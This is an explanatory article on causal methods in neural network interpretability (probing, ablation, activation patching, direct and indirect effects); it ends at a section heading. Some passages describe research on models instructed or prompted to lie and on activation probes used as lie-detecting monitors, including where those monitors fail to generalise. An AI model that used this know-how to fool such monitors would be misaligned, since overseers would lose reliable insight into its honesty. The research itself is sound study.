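# Direct causal effects and correlational evidence in neural network interpretability

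## Background: activations, outputs and causal questions inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside the network. As the network processes an input, each of its parts produces one or more numbers, called activations, and researchers can record all of them. They often find activations that correlate with a property a person would recognise, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a statement. The correlation does not show whether the network's output depends on those activations. To test this, researchers also change activations while the network runs and measure how the output changes. They call the resulting change a causal effect.

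*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes a small experiment with both steps. The researchers gave language models prompts that lead up to the name of an animal, and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations which animal the model would go on to name. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first (F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). The researchers then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in all layers, with those from the last token of a second prompt, and let the model continue. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have named the second prompt's animal. It generally did so less than 10% of the time, and the animal changed at all in under 30% of cases. The researchers concluded that the features the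 probe found are not highly causally relevant.

### From a prompt to logits

The language models in such experiments are transformers, the design behind current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table supplies a vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything that follows as a series of additions to these vectors. Each token position has its own running sum, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer consists of an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each part takes the current residual stream as input, computes an output vector and adds it back in. If h is the residual stream before a layer, then

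h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At the end, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus the output of every attention part and every MLP along the way.

The attention part contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. A head moves information between token positions. It compares a "query" vector computed at one position with "key" vectors computed at that position and the ones before it, then uses the results as weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". A final matrix maps the average into the residual stream. An MLP applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, so information can pass from one position to another only through attention. In the animal experiment, the researchers overwrote the activations at one position, but the tokens that the model wrote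 afterwards could still draw, through attention, on the unchanged words earlier in the prompt.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Newer models use different attention and MLP layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists grouped-query attention and gated MLPs in Llama 3, and latent attention and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3. These layers also add their outputs to a residual stream.

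Researchers usually want a single number to measure the behaviour under study, and a common choice is the logit difference. For example, if a model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" assigns "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 9 (invented figures), the logit difference is 5. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to e raised to the difference of their logits, so the model gives "Rome" about 148 times the probability of "Paris". Adding the same amount to every logit changes the raw logit of "Rome" but not the probabilities or the logit difference, which is one reason to prefer the difference to the raw logit.

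### The computation graph as a causal graph

To speak of causes inside a network, researchers borrow a formalism from statistics, the structural causal model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the correspondence in full. A structural causal model has four ingredients:

- exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables V, whose values the model works out;
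- a set of deterministic functions F, one for each endogenous variable, that compute it from its "parents" among the other variables;
- a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables.

The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps determine. In a language model, the prompt is the exogenous variable, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the functions are the network's operations with their trained weights. The model's computation graph is therefore its causal graph. Arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token position to an earlier one.

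Treating a network as a causal model of its own computation is a claim only about which numbers determine which other numbers. McGrath and colleagues caution that it does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of the world or that it reasons about causes.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the function that normally computes Z with the constant z. Z no longer depends on its parents, so the arrows into it disappear. The arrows out of it stay, and everything downstream is recomputed from the new value. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, introduced the notation in 1995 to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In a neural network, the researcher can literally set the variable by pausing the run at the chosen activation, overwriting it and letting the run continue.

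### Ablation and activation patching

We must still choose the value z. An ablation uses a value that removes a component's normal contribution, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the common versions exactly. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts; that paper averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random.

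To see why the choice of ablation matters, suppose that one coordinate of a head's output is always close to 10, and that the prompt moves it up or down by 1. Zero ablation removes the 10 along with the variation, although later layers receive the 10 on every prompt and it carries no information about this one. Mean ablation keeps the 10 and removes only the variation. Resample ablation might replace a 9 with an 11, which is realistic but wrong for this prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Resampling also depends on the draw, since a single alternative prompt may happen to match the original or conflict badly with it. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts per ablation and found that individual draws varied a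 good deal around their average.

Activation patching also copies a value from another run, but the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP, with its saved counterpart. The run then continues normally, and the researcher compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run. If the logit difference drops from 5 to 1 (invented figures again), the patch has an effect of 4. Repeating this for every MLP shows where the change of landmark matters.

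The choice of second prompt determines what patching tests. An activation in the Colosseum run reflects many facts, including that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence asks for a location. Ablation disturbs all of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence changes only the language and would identify different parts of the network. Patching does not detect components whose activations are the same on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

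The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest, and the other is the corrupted prompt. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour survives without the original value. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour.

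Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested different metrics and corruption methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that these choices could change the interpretability results. They also found tentative evidence that some corruptions put a model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and they suspected that conclusions drawn from such states are unreliable.

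### Three rungs of causal questions

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, often called the causal ladder. Evidence from one level can answer questions at that level or below, but not above. In Pearl's example, a shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, but the owner can't use them to predict what would happen if the price doubled, because customers would respond to the new price.

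Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their running example is refusal (declining to carry out a harmful request).

| Rung | Expression | Question about the network | What a positive answer permits one to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| h) | Do certain activations h correlate with refusal y? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer |
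| Intervention | P(y \| do(h = h̃)) | Does setting the activations to h̃ change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | y with h set to h̃, for one observed prompt | The model complied with this harmful prompt; would it have refused had the activations been h̃? | On this run, the change would have caused refusal |

The first two rungs differ because of confounding. Suppose that an early layer computes whether a prompt contains violent words, and that this value affects both the activation h and, by a separate route, the refusal. Then h predicts refusal well, but overwriting h does not affect the refusal. Intervening reveals this because do(h = h̃) cuts the link from the early layer to h. In the animal experiment, the probe's score belongs to the first rung and the patching result to the second, and the two differed widely.

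Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method's rung supports. They based their coding on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures wording and does not mean that half of the findings are wrong.

The third rung, counterfactuals, is harder to place for a network than for a person. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but a researcher who has the prompt and the weights can check some of them directly. Because the logits follow deterministically from these, the researcher can test the effect of a numerical change by running the same prompt again with h set to h̃. It is harder to test a question posed in words, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognised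 the request as harmful, because the researcher must first know which values of h amount to recognising harm.

### How this differs from medicine and economics

Causal inference developed in fields where experiments are often expensive, unethical or impossible, so many of its methods estimate effects without them. An epidemiologist cannot make people smoke, but can estimate the effect of smoking from records by comparing smokers with non-smokers within groups alike in age, income and anything else that might cause both smoking and disease, then averaging the results across groups. The estimate depends on the assumption that the list of common causes is complete. Pearl notes that in the simplest such case, the data can neither confirm nor refute this assumption. Even a controlled trial cannot measure a drug's effect on an individual patient, because nobody can observe how patients who received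 the drug would have fared without it.

Almost none of these obstacles exist in a neural network. McGrath and colleagues describe the difficulties and advantages of analyzing a network as almost the opposite of those in most real-world causal analysis. The researcher knows every function in the causal model down to the individual parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can set any combination of them as often as needed. Because the researcher can set an activation directly, confounding between it and the output requires no statistical adjustment.

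Epidemiologists work with variables such as "smoked for ten years" and "took aspirin", which people understood before anyone collected data on them. Interpretability researchers work with coordinates of vectors, and apart from the input and the output, these have no obvious meaning. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, which Barez and colleagues describe as responding strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. A researcher can instead treat a whole layer, a head, or a direction in the residual stream as the variable, but the causal graph does not determine which of these is right. McGrath and colleagues intervened on entire layers because they lacked a better unit, and acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse to capture everything relevant.

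## Decodability: what correlation with an activation shows

Researchers usually start with a probe when they want to learn how a vector of activations relates to a recognisable property. The property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Barez and colleagues place the method's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from the layers of neural networks.

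### What a probe measures

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, split a network into two functions. One of them, f₁, turns the input x into the activations h at some layer, and the other, f₂, turns h into the output:

h = f₁(x)

output = f₂(h)

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on n inputs with known labels y₁ … yₙ and records the activations h₁ … hₙ. The researcher then looks for the classifier g, within some simple family, that minimises the average error:

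(1/n) Σ loss(g(hᵢ), yᵢ)

Training adjusts g but not the model's weights. Usually g is a linear probe, g(h) = softmax(Ah + b), where A and b are learned. With two labels, the probe reduces to a single direction w in activation space, and its prediction depends on whether the dot product w·h exceeds a threshold. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

High accuracy on those examples shows that, for inputs like the ones tested, h carries information about y that a function as simple as g can extract. The procedure does not use the later layers, f₂, so replacing their weights with random ones would not change the probe's accuracy.

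High accuracy is also weak evidence about the earlier layers. The network computes h from x, so by the data-processing inequality, h cannot contain more information about y than x does: I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y), where I is mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses this inequality to question what it means for a representation to "encode" a property, and proposes asking how easily a probe can extract the property. Li and colleagues recommend training a second probe of the same kind on the raw input. If this probe does as well as the one trained on h, the network need not have learned anything about the property. Word co-occurrence counts, for example, already contain a rough linear model of geography.

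### How a probe can succeed when the network does not use the property

The probe may learn the task itself. With enough training data, a flexible classifier can compute the label from other information in h, such as which word the activation belongs to, even if the network never computes that label.

A probe can also detect a different property that correlates with the label. In an example from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical function, so a probe for grammatical function may partly be detecting position.

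Finally, the property may be there in h, in just the form that the probe suggests, and the later layers may ignore it.

In all of these cases the activation can still correlate with the network's output, because the input is a common cause of both, as in the earlier example of violent words and refusal. Collecting more prompts may not show whether the later layers use the activation. Suppose each prompt has a property s, equal to +1 or −1. An early layer writes s into two coordinates of the residual stream, so that h₁ = s and h₂ = s, and the later layers compute a logit difference of 3h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ are equal on every prompt, recorded activations and outputs cannot show which one the later layers read, however many prompts we collect.

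Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word, because the decoder only recovers what caused the ripples. The analogy somewhat favours the sceptic, since nothing in a pond reads the ripples, whereas a network has later layers that could read h, although the probe does not show whether they do.

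### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a 2018 recurrent network that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Their tasks included part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. No linguistic pattern connects the words to these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

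A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two would look equally informative if judged only by their accuracy on the real tags. When the task was to find the word each word grammatically depends on, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

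Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about where a network stores information. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from features that make the word easier to identify.

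That explanation also means that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, which is a weakness of control tasks. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that other tests had shown to be highly selective scored 74.48% on random tags and ranked as the least selective of all. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task is artificial, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of a message that conveys the labels. That length includes the description of the probe, so a probe's complexity counts against it.

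These methods all help to separate what is in h from what the probe adds. They do not test whether f₂ reads it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested use by removing a property and watching what happened to the model's behaviour. Their subject was BERT, a transformer from 2018 that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property and then projected the activations so that this probe could no longer work. For a single direction w of length 1, the projection is

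h′ = h − (w·h)w

and therefore w·h′ = 0 for every input. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until a linear probe did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions, since any large deletion could harm the model.

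The table gives their results for the last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label baseline | Directions removed | Word accuracy, original | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
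| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Coarse part of speech and the start of a phrase are both easy to decode. Removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did, while removing the start of a phrase did not lower it. The difference remained when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Removing coarse part of speech then lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, and removing the start of a phrase lowered it from 57.71% to 56.89%.

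The figures for grammatical relations are much less informative, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count this property among those that matter for word prediction. They also report no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (p = 0.871). With six properties, that test could detect only a very strong correlation, so the individual contrasts are better evidence.

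How much BERT uses a property also depends on the layer. With the word visible, linear probes could decode coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11, where word-prediction accuracy fell by 41 points. With the word hidden, information about where a phrase starts mattered somewhat at layers 5 and 7, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in the middle layers but no longer use them by the last.

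A model may still use a property even if removing it does no damage. The projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. After the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. Even if removal does damage, the model may not use the property, because the projection can also remove correlated properties. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests two other methods that aim to remove the target property more precisely.

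### Evidence from larger models

The gap between decodability and use also appears in newer and larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, but interventions along the model's vision–language direction had their largest effect at layer 5. The probe's scores therefore gave no indication of where to intervene.

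In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the gap between probes and the models' own answers through training, using eight checkpoints of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Both were measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Probes reached at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 onward in every model. The AUROC of the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. For most of training, then, the activations held information that the output did not yet reflect.

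Xun also added a vector along each probe's direction and compared the effect with adding one along random directions. The difference was within noise in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, and in four of the remaining five, adding the probe's vector made answers worse. This is good evidence that a direction that can be used to read a property need not be useful for changing behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models did not use the property, since they could have used it along another direction.

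Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe direction that does affect behaviour. The probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had prompted to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 of each list shared only 12 features. Ablating features from both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

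Features chosen for their influence on the answer would be expected to influence it. The 6% figure is more informative because those features shifted the probe's reading the most. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, report a similar gap for attention heads. They had models answer maths problems, compared each head's mean activation before correct and incorrect answers, and found a difference in most heads. An existing steering method picks the heads whose activations best predict correctness and pushes them in the direction associated with correct answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 23.6%, so these heads affected the output, but not in the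 direction the correlation suggested. Dutta and colleagues instead chose eight heads by estimating how far each would push the model toward tokens that tend to begin correct answers. Steering these heads raised accuracy to 45.0%, compared with 41.1% for eight random heads from the same part of the network.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about whether the model uses the signal. A difference in means is a weak test of decodability, since the means of any finite sample will differ a little. The pushes can also be very large, over 15 standard deviations in one setting for Llama, and a head may fail to help under such a push even if the model relies on the head's ordinary signal.

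*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between behaviour and a geometric pattern. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper computes a "factuality direction" from the mean activation on false statements to the mean on true ones, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. The two directions are roughly parallel in the earlier layers, then rotate apart until they are nearly opposite.

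To look for a causal link between rotation and behaviour, Yang and colleagues patched attention heads in the honest run, replacing their activations with the same heads' averages from the lying run. Patching a handful of heads produced most of the change in the answer and also produced rotation. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. In their introduction they write of evidence for a causal link, but in the results they say only that rotation and behaviour appear to have "some common cause", which fits the evidence better. The heads could cause the rotation, which then causes the lie, or they could cause both separately. The late-layer direction could also mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which an instruction to lie reverses. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would have to prevent the rotation while leaving the heads' other effects in place.

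### Attention maps and feature descriptions

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. These weights can follow a grammatical relation even when the model doesn't depend entirely on that head to work out the relation. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small (2019) that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". They then scored the model's preference between a continuation that suits flowers and one that suits beds, where 1 means the model behaves as if the flower were the only noun and 0 as if the bed were. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

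The effect was significantly larger than that of random heads on only one of the study's two measures. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may carry the same information elsewhere, or that the attention pattern may result from its syntactic processing rather than cause it. They tested 48 sentences on one small model, so other models may rely on such heads more.

Automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features are correlational for a similar reason. A language model processes passages on which a feature is active and generates a description of what they have in common. The description can be accurate about the passages without explaining how the feature affects the output. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which features selected for "reasoning" often tracked particular words.

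### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful even if it shows only correlation. It could warn that a model is about to lie, just as a barometer predicts storms although moving its needle does not change the weather. Xun likewise argues that a probe could serve as an early-warning sensor for models whose activations are easy to read but hard to steer.

A monitor needs the information it reads to stay correlated with the behaviour during use. If that condition holds, even information that later layers ignore can support a good detector. A probe that has learned a correlated property instead of the intended one is riskier, because the correlation may disappear when the prompts change.

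Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on the path of a model's activations through its layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was 90% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% on instructions whose wording was absent from the training data. Even this may overstate the value of the activations, since the prompt contained the instruction to lie, and a classifier given only the prompt might also have done well. In a harder test, the model played roles such as a salesperson who earns commission, and nobody told it to lie. The classifier trained on explicit instructions was 68% accurate on this test, compared with 82% for one trained on the role-play itself.

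## Direct, indirect and total effects: three uses of the same words

When researchers intervene on a network's activations, they often call the resulting change in the output a "direct effect". The term comes from epidemiology, where it has an exact definition, but in interpretability it can refer to at least three different quantities. Even in a network of five variables, these three quantities can equal 2, −2 and 0.

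### Origins in epidemiology

An effect is indirect if it reaches the outcome through a third variable, called a mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. Comparing women who take the pill with women who do not gives the total effect, in which the harm and the protection partly cancel. The total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant, and therefore on marital status and other social factors. The direct effect is what the pill does other than by preventing pregnancy. It reflects a more stable biological relationship, so it carries over more easily from one population to another.

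Pearl's paper first appeared in 2001 and built on work by two epidemiologists. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give a biased answer. They also showed that randomising the exposure alone is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl adopted their definition of a "pure direct effect" but renamed it the "natural direct effect", as Robins and Richardson recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010).

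### Controlled and natural effects

Let X be the cause, Z the mediator and Y the outcome, and let X change from a reference value x* to a new value x. For a single case, such as one patient, write Y(x) for the value of Y after setting X to x, and Z(x) for the value of Z after the same intervention. Write Y(x, z) for the value of Y after setting both X and Z. In this notation, Pearl's definitions are:

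- total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)
- controlled direct effect at z = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)
- natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

Researchers then average each quantity over many cases.

Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. For the controlled direct effect, the researcher gives everyone the same dose of aspirin and compares patients who receive the drug with patients who do not. Each dose has its own controlled direct effect. For the natural direct effect, each patient receives the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, each patient does not receive the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have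 taken with the drug.

The controlled and natural direct effects can disagree. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher fixes the aspirin dose above zero. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if the side effect were removed needs the natural one.

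There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating the indirect route would require blocking the direct arrow from X to Y, and there is no variable on that arrow to hold fixed.

In medicine, natural effects are controversial because they combine two situations that no patient can be in at once. To measure the natural direct effect, a researcher would have to treat a patient while holding their aspirin at the dose they would have taken untreated. Robins and Richardson point out that, without further assumptions, no randomised experiment on the exposure, mediator and outcome corresponds to this quantity. Some critics regard claims about it as unscientific because no such experiment could refute them. In a neural network, a researcher can combine the two situations by patching Z from the reference run into the run on the new input.

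The name "natural indirect effect" also has two meanings. Pearl keeps the cause at its reference value and changes the mediator to the value it would take under the new cause. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cause at its new value and returns the mediator to its reference value, which gives Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x*)). The paper calls Pearl's version the "pure indirect effect". The paper's own version and the natural direct effect always add up to the total effect, because the term Y(x, Z(x*)) cancels. Pearl's version is guaranteed to do so only under further conditions, such as linearity.

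If the clean prompt supplies the new value and the corrupted prompt supplies the reference value, Pearl's version corresponds to denoising and the other version to noising. A researcher who reports only "the natural indirect effect of this head" therefore hasn't said which activation went into which run.

### The direct effect of an input change

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced mediation analysis as a way to study the inside of language models. The paper applied it to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019.

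A typical prompt was "The nurse said that". As the outcome, they took the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, here "he", divided by the probability of the one that fits it, here "she". A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. The input change replaced the profession with a word of definite gender, so that "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". If y is the ratio, the total effect is

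total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

In one worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect was about 93.

The mediators were neurons and attention heads. The natural indirect effect through one neuron was measured with activation patching, by writing the neuron's value at "man" in the second prompt into the run on the first prompt, at "nurse". For the natural direct effect, the word was changed to "man" but the neuron was kept at its "nurse" value.

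The direct effect here is an effect of changing the word. It covers every route from that word to the pronoun except the one through the chosen neuron, including routes through thousands of other neurons. A large direct effect means that the new word can change the output while this neuron stays the same. The indirect effect measures what the neuron itself contributes, so it is the relevant effect for a researcher who wants to know whether a representation matters.

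For neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For attention heads, they used sentences from existing tests of pronoun resolution, including Winobias. For example, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed the input by replacing "she" with "he" and treated a head's attention weights as the mediator.

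| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron indirect effects, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 82 | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
| Small | 117 | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 345 | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Large | 774 | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

An untrained copy of GPT-2 small had total effects of only 0.12 on the professions and 0.07 on Winobias, so the bias came from training. The Winobias figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed the examples with negative total effects and the weakest quarter of the rest. The total effect for GPT-2 small was 0.115 on the full set, compared with 0.249 on the filtered set.

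In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads produced as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the procedure, which picked heads that increased it, left them out. With all the heads patched together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version except the smallest. The remaining direct effect may come partly from the pronoun's own representation, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely whoever came earlier in the sentence.

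Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of these neurons were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. The embedding layer's large share is not very informative, because some neurons there must carry the difference between the two words: overwriting the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" gives the same run as changing the word in the prompt. For the same reason, patching all neurons at once gives an indirect effect equal to the total effect and a direct effect of zero.

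The effects of single neurons add up to far less than the effect of patching them all. In GPT-2 small, for example, the figures are 4.0 and 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but part of the gap could come from measuring effects on a ratio. Suppose patching either of two neurons triples the ratio, whether or not the other is patched. Each has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 alone, so their effects sum to 4, but patching both multiplies the ratio by 9, an effect of 8. The two contributions would add up exactly on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale of the logit difference.

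In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) redefined the effects as logarithms of odds ratios for a related reason. They wanted the total effect to break down into a direct and an indirect part. They were testing whether models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which may describe something they did only together.

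A second early study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), applied mediation analysis to grammar. It changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or the reverse, for example "author" to "authors", and measured the probability of the originally wrong verb form divided by the probability of the originally right one. It used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. When the verb came straight after the subject, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, far above those for gender bias. The study reported total effects and the indirect effects of neurons, but no direct effects.

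The neurons' indirect effects followed two patterns across the layers of GPT-2. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects kept growing toward the last layer. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked at the embedding layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms for agreement. A simpler explanation is possible if the patched neurons were at the subject's position, as they were at the profession word in Vig and colleagues' study. At the top of the network, no attention layer remains to carry information from an earlier word to the position where the model predicts the verb, so patching the earlier word there would have no effect. But this explanation would not account for all of the results, because XLNet, a model trained on many different word orders, followed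 a single pattern that fell to zero in the last layer on every structure, even when the verb came directly after the subject.

### The direct effect of a component

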